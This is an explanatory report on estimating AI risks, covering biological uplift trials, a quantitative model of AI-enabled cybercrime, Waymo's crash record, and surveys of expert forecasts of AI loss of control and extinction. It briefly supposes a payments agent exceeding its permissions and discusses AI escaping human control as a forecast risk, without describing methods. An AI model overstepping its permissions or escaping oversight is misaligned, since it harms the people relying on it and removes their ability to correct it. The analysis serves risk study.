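AI could increase the risk by raising the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, or the harm from each success. Researchers call the increase from AI "uplift". They can measure part of it by giving people harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills.

In 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 77 novices could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). This result alone gives no sign that AI helped.

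But nine successes are too few to rule out a large effect. A standard calculation gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the two success rates, so AI might have made novices much less likely to finish or nearly three times as likely. The trial would have needed about 640 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

The individual tasks provide more information, because many more people completed at least one. An analysis after the trial estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although the interval again included no effect. A small advantage on each task could matter over a whole sequence. If an attacker had to complete three such tasks, and the factor of 1.4 applied to each one given success on those before it, the chance of completing all three would rise by

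1.4³ ≈ 2.7.

This falls just inside the interval for the full sequence, so the trial supports neither alarm nor reassurance with much confidence.

The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. Even a new trial would apply mainly to novices. AI might help trained biologists more, because they can recognise wrong answers, or less, because they need less advice. Laboratory work is also only part of an attack, and people who volunteer for a study may differ from those who would attempt an attack.

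### Forecasts and developers' thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) tried to estimate the risk as a whole. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell to 0.4 percent if there were also safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

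Most of the forecasters did not expect a model to do this well on the test before 2030. The institute then reported that one had already done so by April 2025. The condition was therefore met almost at once, so the experts' forecast of 1.5 percent applied to the present unless the safeguards were in place. They had misjudged the date, which was the part of the question that someone could check, but that error doesn't show that they were wrong about the danger.

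We will learn very little about the rest from experience. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97 percent if the true annual risk is 0.3 percent, and 86 percent if it is 1.5 percent. Someone who initially thought the two annual figures equally likely would still give the higher one a 47 percent chance after ten such years.

Developers make a narrower judgement about what their models can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated the model as having "High" biological capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help with known threats. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Companies use these judgements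 to decide which safeguards to apply. The judgements don't estimate how likely an attack is, and outsiders can't fully reproduce them, partly because publishing every test could help an attacker.

The two-city problem also applies to safeguards. If one developer makes its model refuse dangerous requests, an attacker can try another company's model or one he can run on his own computer. A trial of the best-protected model would then underestimate the help available to him, just as the fixed probabilities underestimated the danger to the southern city.

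### Attempts and successes

The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

(attempts per year) × (chance of success, given an attempt).

Larger trials could narrow the range for part of the second factor, especially if researchers repeated them with new models and more experienced participants. But suppose an attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, and a trial shows that AI doubles it. With one attempt every ten years, the average interval between successful attacks would fall from 10,000 years to 5,000. With ten attempts a year, it would fall from 100 years to 50. Even with the doubling established, the estimated interval would still vary by a factor of 100 because the number of attempts is uncertain.

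Biological attackers, unlike cybercriminals, make too few attempts for analysts to estimate a rate by counting them. Intelligence agencies may know of plots that never became public, but they can't share all the evidence, and their records cover people who made their plans before capable AI models existed. AI might encourage more people to try even if it gave them little real help, because their decision would depend on what they believed it could do. A laboratory trial can measure how often novices succeed at an assigned task, but not how many people outside the laboratory will decide to attempt an attack, so that number remains a judgement.

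## AI-enabled cybercrime: a quantitative model of misuse

Cybercriminals attack far more often than biological terrorists do. A single ransomware gang, which locks a firm's files and demands money to unlock them, may attempt several attacks a week. Police forces, government agencies and security companies publish figures on the results. If the risk from any misuse of AI can be defensibly estimated, cybercrime is a likely candidate.

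Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to produce such estimates. Most of the core team worked at the research organisation SaferAI. They built nine models of attacks by criminals or governments, and in each one

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then estimated how each one would change if attackers had AI of a given ability. The table shows the direction of each change for the best AI available in October 2025.

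| Attacker | Target | Attack | Estimated damage with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Small firms and banks | Invoice fraud | Higher (largest rise) |
| One to three criminals | Organisations holding private data | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Small firms | Theft and sale of login details | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Banks, shops and telecom companies | Overloading online services | Higher |
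| About ten professionals | Small firms | Ransomware | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Large firms | Ransomware | Lower |
| State-backed group | Regional power company | Sabotage | Higher |
| State-backed group | Multi-state power company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Leading state's top unit | Weapons manufacturer | Espionage | Lower |

The seven rises are weaker evidence than they look, because Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

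### A ransomware scenario without AI

In the scenario for small firms, a gang of about ten people attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang is an "affiliate" of a larger criminal group, meaning it rents that group's ransomware in return for a share of the ransom. It locks the victim's data and threatens to publish stolen copies.

Nobody has a list of such gangs, so Murray and colleagues worked down from a larger number. The ransomware group LockBit had 193 affiliates at its peak. They assumed 150 for each of the three largest groups and 50 for each of five others, or 700 in all, and took about 200 of these to be gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40 percent of the gangs attack firms of this size, that 40 percent of those both lock and steal data, and that 29 percent of those get in by the route the scenario covers:

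200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 9.

They rounded this to 10, with a 5th percentile of 1 and a 95th percentile of 40. Some of the shares come from industry reports that disagree. One report implied the 40 percent share for gangs that both lock and steal data, but others found data theft in 83 to 96 percent of cases, some of which may have involved theft alone. Using 90 percent instead would have given about 21 gangs.

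Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attacks a gang attempts each year in three ways. A gang has enough working time for about 150. Past cases suggest about 35 successful attacks a year for a gang of ten, which implies 350 attempts if 10 percent succeed. If a gang needs one ransom a month to keep going and 30 percent of victims pay, it has to make 400 attempts at the same success rate. The researchers settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

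The chance of success depends on nine technical steps, all of which have to work. The estimate for each step assumes that the previous one succeeded. The most likely values range from 50 to 90 percent, and their product is 6.4 percent, which does not match the 10 percent used to calculate the number of attempts. At 6.4 percent, the calculations that gave 350 and 400 attempts would give about 550 and 630, both above the top of the range.

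With the most likely value for every factor, the scenario produces

10 × 200 × 0.064 = 128 successful attacks a year.

If 30 percent of victims pay, the gangs collect about 38 ransoms a year, or about four per gang, which is a third of the number each gang was assumed to need. At the $100,000 average the gangs hope for, the ransoms total $3.8 million, and the victims also have to pay to restore their systems.

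Multiplying the most likely values can also understate expected damage, because a lopsided range has a mean above its most likely value. For quantities such as the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with lowest value *a*, highest value *b* and most likely value *m*, whose mean is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6.

With a lowest value of 1, a highest of 40 and a most likely value of 10, the mean is 13.5. The model therefore uses Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws a value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of yearly damage. A Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which, connects the factors to the AI's test scores, so changing a score changes the distributions of the factors that depend on it.

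### From test scores to changes in crime

The scores come from two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of security puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. To connect the scores to crime, Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They gave two rounds of estimates under the IDEA protocol, but only for the scenario for small firms.

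Experts estimated the value each factor would take if attackers had an AI that could solve a given benchmark task and every easier one. With ten factors and five tasks for each, every expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and a reason. The nine experts answered no seed questions, and their answers counted equally. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked that value, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

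The next step is to decide which tasks a real AI model counts as able to solve. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues knew of was five solved tasks, which came 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st on their list of 47 tasks, ranked from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113, so they counted the model as able to solve as many of the easiest tasks as possible without the sum of their ranks exceeding 113. That gave 14 tasks, whose ranks add up to 105; a 15th would have raised the sum to 120. The model had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks, and they acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

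The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. For quantities, their disagreement also grew as the tasks became harder. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 1. The experts also gave no estimates for four of the nine technical steps, because these already succeeded at least 85 percent of the time. With those four fixed, the chance of technical success can't exceed

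0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.585,

which is about nine times the value without AI. The number of gangs has no such limit.

The experts also disagreed about how criminals would behave. Some thought AI would let new gangs form in countries where the law is weak. Others replied that technical skill is not the main obstacle, because a gang first has to be accepted as an affiliate, and LockBit asked applicants for a one-bitcoin deposit. Many also found it hard to judge from a coding test whether AI would persuade more victims to pay. Better scores on either benchmark would not settle these questions.

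### Language models as estimators

Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, too many for a small group of experts. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce the estimates, answering as each of five imaginary specialists, such as a malware analyst or a network defender. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In the scenario for small firms, where the two methods could be compared, the language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 percent. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If its figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each 55 percent lower, the total would be lower by a factor of 11. The human experts' actual estimate of the increase in total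 damage was in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

This comparison can't show which estimates are more accurate, since nobody knows the true values. The close agreement on probabilities is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the language model was given the value each factor would have without AI. If the human experts also started from that value, both sets of estimates would tend to stay near it. The five imaginary specialists agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but they were all the same model and could share the same mistakes. The model sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, although it had been told that this AI could solve the easier ones too.

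The way the language model set its ranges may also explain the two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce damage. Its explanations included the possibility that current AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But its ranges for the world with AI also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those for the world without AI, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. For example, if the range for the number of gangs changes from 1–40 to 5–16, with 10 still the most likely value, the mean falls from 13.5 to 10.2. If all four factors fell by the same proportion, estimated damage would drop by about two-thirds even with every best guess unchanged. The same tendency could have made the increases in the other scenarios look too small.

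### How wide the estimates are

Murray and colleagues mainly show the spread of their results in charts that mark the middle half of each distribution. The inputs for small firms allow a rough estimate of the full spread. Without AI, the 95th percentile is 40 times the 5th for the number of gangs and almost seven times the 5th for attempts. If the errors in all the factors are independent and roughly log-normal, the upper end of the 90 percent interval for the number of ransoms paid each year is about 150 times the lower end. This excludes uncertainty about the cost of an attack.

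The human experts' estimates with AI are similarly wide. Their mean lies above the 75th percentile, which in a log-normal distribution happens only if the 95th percentile is at least 85 times the 5th. An estimate this wide could not show whether a new AI model had increased yearly damage by 50 percent.

Murray and colleagues do not yet recommend using their exact numbers for decisions. They consider them more useful for comparisons, such as which defences to improve first. Even the comparisons are uncertain, since none of the four factors explained most of the change in every scenario. They published the numbers anyway because specific figures let experts pinpoint their disagreements. For example, nobody could have found the mismatch between success rates of 6.4 and 10 percent if they had written only that gangs attack often and sometimes succeed.

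Numerical predictions are also easier to test against events. In their earlier paper on method, Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly figures show no increase, reviewers know something is wrong. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

Smaller predictions are harder to check because ransomware payments also change for other reasons. Analysts at the company Chainalysis reported that payments passed $1 billion in 2023, a record, and then fell by about 36 percent in 2024. Suppose that AI had raised payments by half in a year when they would otherwise have fallen by 36 percent. The total would have been

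0.64 × 1.5 = 0.96

of the previous year's, and the increase due to AI would have been invisible.

### Plentiful records of a changing process

Cyberattacks happen often, but people disagree about what counts as one. Murray and colleagues found a report of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. They estimated that roughly 3,000 people work as affiliates, which would mean more than 160,000 attempts each. The report probably counted every malicious email or automated scan, whereas Murray and colleagues count an attempt only when a gang tries to break into a particular system. Such attempts are rarely recorded when they fail, because gangs advertise their successes and many victims keep quiet. The data are therefore much better on successful attacks than on success rates.

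The process also changes quickly. Police disrupted LockBit in February 2024, and the average payment to its affiliates fell from about $30,000 that year to about $5,000 in 2025. The number of active ransomware groups rose from 68 in 2023 to 95 in 2024. Murray and colleagues defined their scenarios narrowly to make each one more accurate, but this left only about ten gangs in the scenario for small firms. A few arrests could therefore make that estimate out of date.

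AI is changing faster still. The UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, measures the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The institute first estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models have since exceeded both trends. Over two years, the length would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second.

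Murray and colleagues designed their method so that when a better AI model appears, an analyst can enter its benchmark scores and get a new estimate without asking the experts again. Once AI can solve the hardest benchmark tasks, however, further progress has no effect on the estimate. The experts' answers can also go out of date if criminals or their victims change how they work.

The models also leave out any response by defenders. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, and they assume that attackers can get past an AI model's safeguards. Both choices make the estimates higher than they would be if defences improved or safeguards held. Jackson and colleagues identify a related weakness in older methods of estimating cyber risk. These methods were designed for human attackers whose abilities change slowly, so they can't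 represent AI that improves quickly or attacks on its own.

For routine crime, frequent revision can make up for some of these weaknesses, as it does for burglary insurers. A security company that sees thousands of attacks a year would still struggle to separate the effect of AI from other changes, but it would soon notice any error in its total.

### Routine losses and rare disasters

An attack on a power grid could do far more damage than an ordinary ransomware attack, and there are far fewer cases to learn from. Expected yearly damage doesn't show this difference. Ten thousand attacks that cost $100,000 each do $1 billion of damage a year. An attack with a 1 percent yearly chance of doing $100 billion of damage has the same expected cost, but in 99 years out of 100 it costs nothing. Records of the smaller attacks provide almost no information about the risk of the large one.

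Losses from single attacks probably have a fat tail, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose they follow a power law with a tail exponent α greater than 1. The share of expected damage that comes from attacks costing more than *k* times the smallest loss is then

*k*^(1 − α).

If α is 1.5, attacks that cost more than 1,000 times the smallest loss make up 3 percent of expected damage. If α is 1.1, they make up half, even though only one attack in 2,000 is that large. An analyst who estimated α at 1.3 from 100 recorded losses would have a 95 percent interval from about 1.05 to 1.55, and so could not rule out either value.

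Murray and colleagues asked for ranges around average damage and did not model the tail separately. Their distribution for quantities also has a fixed upper limit, so it gives no probability to larger values. They suggest that separate models of extreme losses would be more accurate, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of damage exceeding a given amount.

In their most damaging power-grid scenario, a state-backed group cuts electricity to about a million American customers. The precedents they list are separate incidents that each resemble only one part of the attack. Even 20 years without such an attack would show only that its yearly chance was probably below 15 percent. The number of attempts is also hard to interpret as a rate, because the group prepares the attack and saves it for a future international crisis. A government then decides whether to carry it out, and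 one crisis could lead to several such attacks at once.

The calculation fails for attacks that nobody has yet tried. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium processing plant. If none has ever done so, the number of attackers without AI is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. An analyst would instead have to estimate how many would try once they had capable AI, with no past attempts to base the estimate on.

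## Driverless cars: AI accidents that can be counted

Driverless taxis repeat the same kind of trip thousands of times a day. In the United States, their operators have to report crashes to the federal government, and their crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers, who cover billions of miles in the same cities. Analysts don't need to guess how many people will try to cause harm, as they do with biological attacks. These crashes are more like the accidents car insurers already price than any other accidents AI could cause.

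### How many miles without a death

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate was no higher. If each mile carries the same small chance of a death, the rule of three gives

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

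A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

The 275 million miles must include no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, about 5 billion miles would give an even chance of showing it. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million miles without one would be enough to show a rate no worse than that.

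The number of miles needed also depends on what counts as an event. Driverless Future objects that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes gives 291 million miles. But a fatal crash can also involve several vehicles, and it would count against a driverless fleet if any of them belonged to that fleet. If the average fatal crash involved 1.5 vehicles, the rate at which human-driven vehicles are involved in fatal crashes would be 1.5 times the rate of the crashes themselves, and about 194 million miles would be enough.

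### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, but Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. According to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026), another vehicle struck a pedestrian in August 2026 and threw the person into the path of an empty Waymo car. A count that ignores fault would include this death.

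Waymo compares its crashes with police records from the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. The table shows the crash counts implied by Waymo's published percentages. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's count but not for errors in the crash rate for human drivers.

| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
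|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The first row is less certain than its interval suggests. The count did not rise in the six months after December 2025, when Waymo's figures already implied three such crashes. But Waymo counts a crash as serious only after it obtains the police report, and some recent reports may still be missing.

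These are a company's figures about its own product, although its researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal and anyone can download the data. *Rise of the machines* (Eric Teoh and colleagues, 2026) is an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It includes only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with an interval of roughly 60 to 76 percent if the only uncertainty is chance variation in Waymo's count.

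The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports crash rates that were lower than human drivers' by 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin. At the average human rate for the four cities, people would have about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result by nearly half.

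### Is the comparison fair?

Police never hear about many minor crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, rather than 82 percent.

Empty cars also make the injury record of driverless cars look better. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that about half of driverless crashes had no passenger in the car. Above a certain severity, 28 percent of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 percent of human-driven crashes. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28 percent rose to 44 percent, which removed about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and its airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as its injury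 crashes.

Jang also compared crashes without using mileage. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This comparison is useful because companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo published enough mileage for IIHS to calculate a rate.

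The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison if driverless taxis replace a typical mix of drivers, but it doesn't show whether the taxis are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo's crashes were also more often on slow streets. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on streets with limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes.

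Insurance claims provide another check, because people often claim for damage they never report to the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied 25.3 million miles of driving and found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86 and 90 percent compared with drivers of recent car models. A US insurers' association still wants more evidence on the frequency, cost and causes of claims, according to Washington (2026) in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

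None of these objections comes close to explaining the whole difference. The estimate of Waymo's ordinary injury rate is defensible, and if it is wrong, outsiders could discover that within months.

### New software and new cities

Waymo's total combines miles driven with many versions of its software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion of Kalra and Paddock's calculation, one safety researcher pointed out that we can be sure all past miles are relevant only if nothing has changed. He and his colleagues prefer to ask how much the driving adds to the evidence engineers had before the cars went on the road.

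A new software version starts with no driving record, and how quickly a problem shows up depends on how common the crashes are. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 3.5 million miles a week in its four longest-running cities. To have a good chance of noticing that an update had doubled the crash rate, an analyst would need enough miles to expect about ten crashes at the old rate. That would take about four weeks for injury crashes and about five years for crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, by which time Waymo would have replaced the software many times.

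So far there is no sign that new versions are worse. Waymo reported 0.71 injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025. The rate for the next six months works out at about 0.59 in the same four cities, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

New cities change the conditions instead. Waymo's injury rates in its five reported cities range from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, which suggests that a sixth city with similar streets and weather would not be very different. Insurers can combine such evidence by credibility weighting, which averages a city's own record with the record from elsewhere and gives the local record more weight as it grows. If a new city had two injury crashes in its first million miles and its record received a weight of 10 percent, the estimate would be

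(0.1 × 2) + (0.9 × 0.67) ≈ 0.8 crashes per million miles.

This works only if the old cities are a suitable reference class. None of the cities in Waymo's earlier data gets much snow, but Denver does, and Waymo announced in July 2026 that it was preparing to drive there without human specialists. It had already suspended service in Atlanta because of flooding, according to Claims Journal (2026).

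### One fault in every car

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco. Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo stopped its service across the city that evening, after videos showed its cars holding up traffic, and resumed the next day. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm the safest choice. Waymo received more of these requests than it could answer, according to its statement in Smart Cities Dive.

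Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars normally send ten. If a power cut raises the number to 60, the backlog grows by 40 a minute and reaches 2,400 after an hour. No car has to malfunction for this to happen. Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals during an actual power cut, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Such a backlog is a common-cause failure, in which one event puts demands on every car and on the staff who are supposed to help them at the same time.

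Waymo's crash rates don't include cars that stall in a junction without touching anything, though these cars could still do harm. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen in the road.

A software fault can also repeat the same dangerous mistake across a fleet. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that in December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update software that had caused cars to pass stopped school buses while children were getting on or off. By late January, its cars had illegally passed school buses at least 19 times in Austin since the start of the school year. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, says that on 12 January 2026, after the recall, a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to a prompt from a car near a stopped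 bus. The car then drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. There was no crash.

These incidents are precursors that gave regulators a reason to act before a child died. But even if none of the 19 passes hurt anyone, we could conclude only that the chance of harm per pass was probably below 15 percent. Austin also has the lowest injury rate of Waymo's five cities, so the fault didn't show up in its average. One advantage of shared software over human drivers is that a single update can correct every car.

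### Miles are the wrong trials for a shared failure

For ordinary crashes, each mile driven is close to a separate trial. But if every car has the same hidden fault, another million miles on normal days reveals almost nothing about it. The relevant trials are software updates, citywide emergencies or whole years of operation, which have been far fewer.

Waymo has offered robotaxi rides since 2020. Six years without a fleet-wide disaster would rule out only yearly chances above about 39 percent, however many miles the cars had driven. If Waymo had released 100 updates without a disaster, the chance per update would probably be below 3 percent, but a company that releases 20 updates a year could then still have a 45 percent chance of disaster each year. Engineers surely have better evidence from simulations and tests than from the crash record.

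A rare failure shared across a fleet can add more expected deaths than all its ordinary crashes. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and causes one death every two years in ordinary crashes. Human drivers would cause about two deaths a year over that distance. If there is also a 1 percent chance each year that a bad update kills 500 people before anyone can stop the cars, the fleet's expected deaths rise from 0.5 to 5.5 a year, more than twice the human figure. Yet there is a 95 percent chance that the first five years will pass without such a disaster, in which case the fleet will look four times as safe as human drivers.

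### Other AI accidents

Some other AI systems also do many similar tasks whose results people can check. The table compares driverless taxis with three other possible uses of AI.

| System | What analysts could count | Comparison with people | Possible shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Crashes per mile | Crash records from the same cities | Every car stops or misjudges the same hazard |
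| AI that reads X-rays | Missed tumours per scan | Radiologists reading the same scans | Every hospital misses the same kind of tumour |
| Agent that makes a bank's payments | Wrong payments per million | Error rates of existing staff and software | The agent sends a whole day's payments twice |
| Agent that runs part of a power grid | Small faults and corrections | Past operators, but few large blackouts | A wrong response spreads a fault across a region |

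A payments agent that made a million payments a day and got one in 100,000 wrong would make 3,650 errors a year, enough to measure its error rate to within about 3 percent. But if it sent one day's payments twice, it would make as many errors as it would in 274 ordinary years. Several banks' agents might also fail together if they used the same underlying model. Nor would the error rate cover an agent that exceeded its permissions.

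The power grid is less like the insurer's problem. An AI agent might balance supply and demand correctly millions of times, but those routine decisions would be little evidence of how it would respond if a storm brought down several power lines at once. Such emergencies are rare, each one changes how engineers run the grid, and a mistake at one plant can overload others.

Even where events are common, analysts need to know how much people use the system. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used California's driverless mileage to convert a database of AI incidents into a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. It warns against comparing this rate directly with human crash rates, because the incidents include near misses and come from several places, while the miles come only from California. Most other AI systems lack even an imperfect public record of use, so a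 rise in reported incidents could mean more failures, more use or better reporting.

A company can limit shared failures by first releasing an update to one car in 100. This would expose a fault that caused frequent crashes, but would miss one that appears only in a citywide power cut, unless a power cut happened during the trial. A grid operator can first let an AI agent recommend actions while people make the decisions, but real emergencies will still be rare. The operator has to simulate other emergencies, and a simulation contains only the failures its designers thought to include.

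## AI loss of control: forecasts without a reference class

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by escaping human control, so there are no past cases to count, and any probability for this risk has to come from asking people what they think. Most published figures give the chance that AI will cause human extinction, rather than the chance that people will lose control of it. They therefore include extinction through deliberate misuse and leave out any loss of control that most people would survive.

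### The estimates and their spread

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

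The AI experts disagreed among themselves even more than the two groups disagreed with each other. A quarter of them gave 12 percent or more, and a quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's forecasts, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

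The institute then studied the disagreement more closely in Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. At the start, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25 percent and the sceptics' was 0.10 percent, a 250-fold gap. At the end, the estimates were 20 percent and 0.12 percent, a gap of about 170-fold. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to the danger, not because a sceptic had persuaded them.

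Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between their forecasts. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring them closer together, but the answer to one of the best would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from how often more intelligent species have wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. These are two different reference classes, and the evidence about AI doesn't show which one it belongs to.

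| Group | Year asked | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Concerned group, after discussion | 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, after discussion | 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
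| Published AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |

The last two rows come from surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group collected the newer answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median doubled between the two surveys, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People probably prefer round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when a small share change their answers. Only about 10 percent of the researchers invited to the later survey replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

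Self-selected respondents can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event on the subject at Harvard University nearly the same question, and their median answer before the event was around 50 percent.

The wording of a question can affect the answer more than who answers it. In another survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "one in X", the median was roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. People with a settled probability in mind would have given the same answer both ways.

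More recent figures are often around 10 percent. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question and found a similar figure. But the models learned from text that people wrote, probably including articles about these surveys, so their answers are not independent evidence.

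Forecasts with an earlier deadline are easier to check. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 percent.

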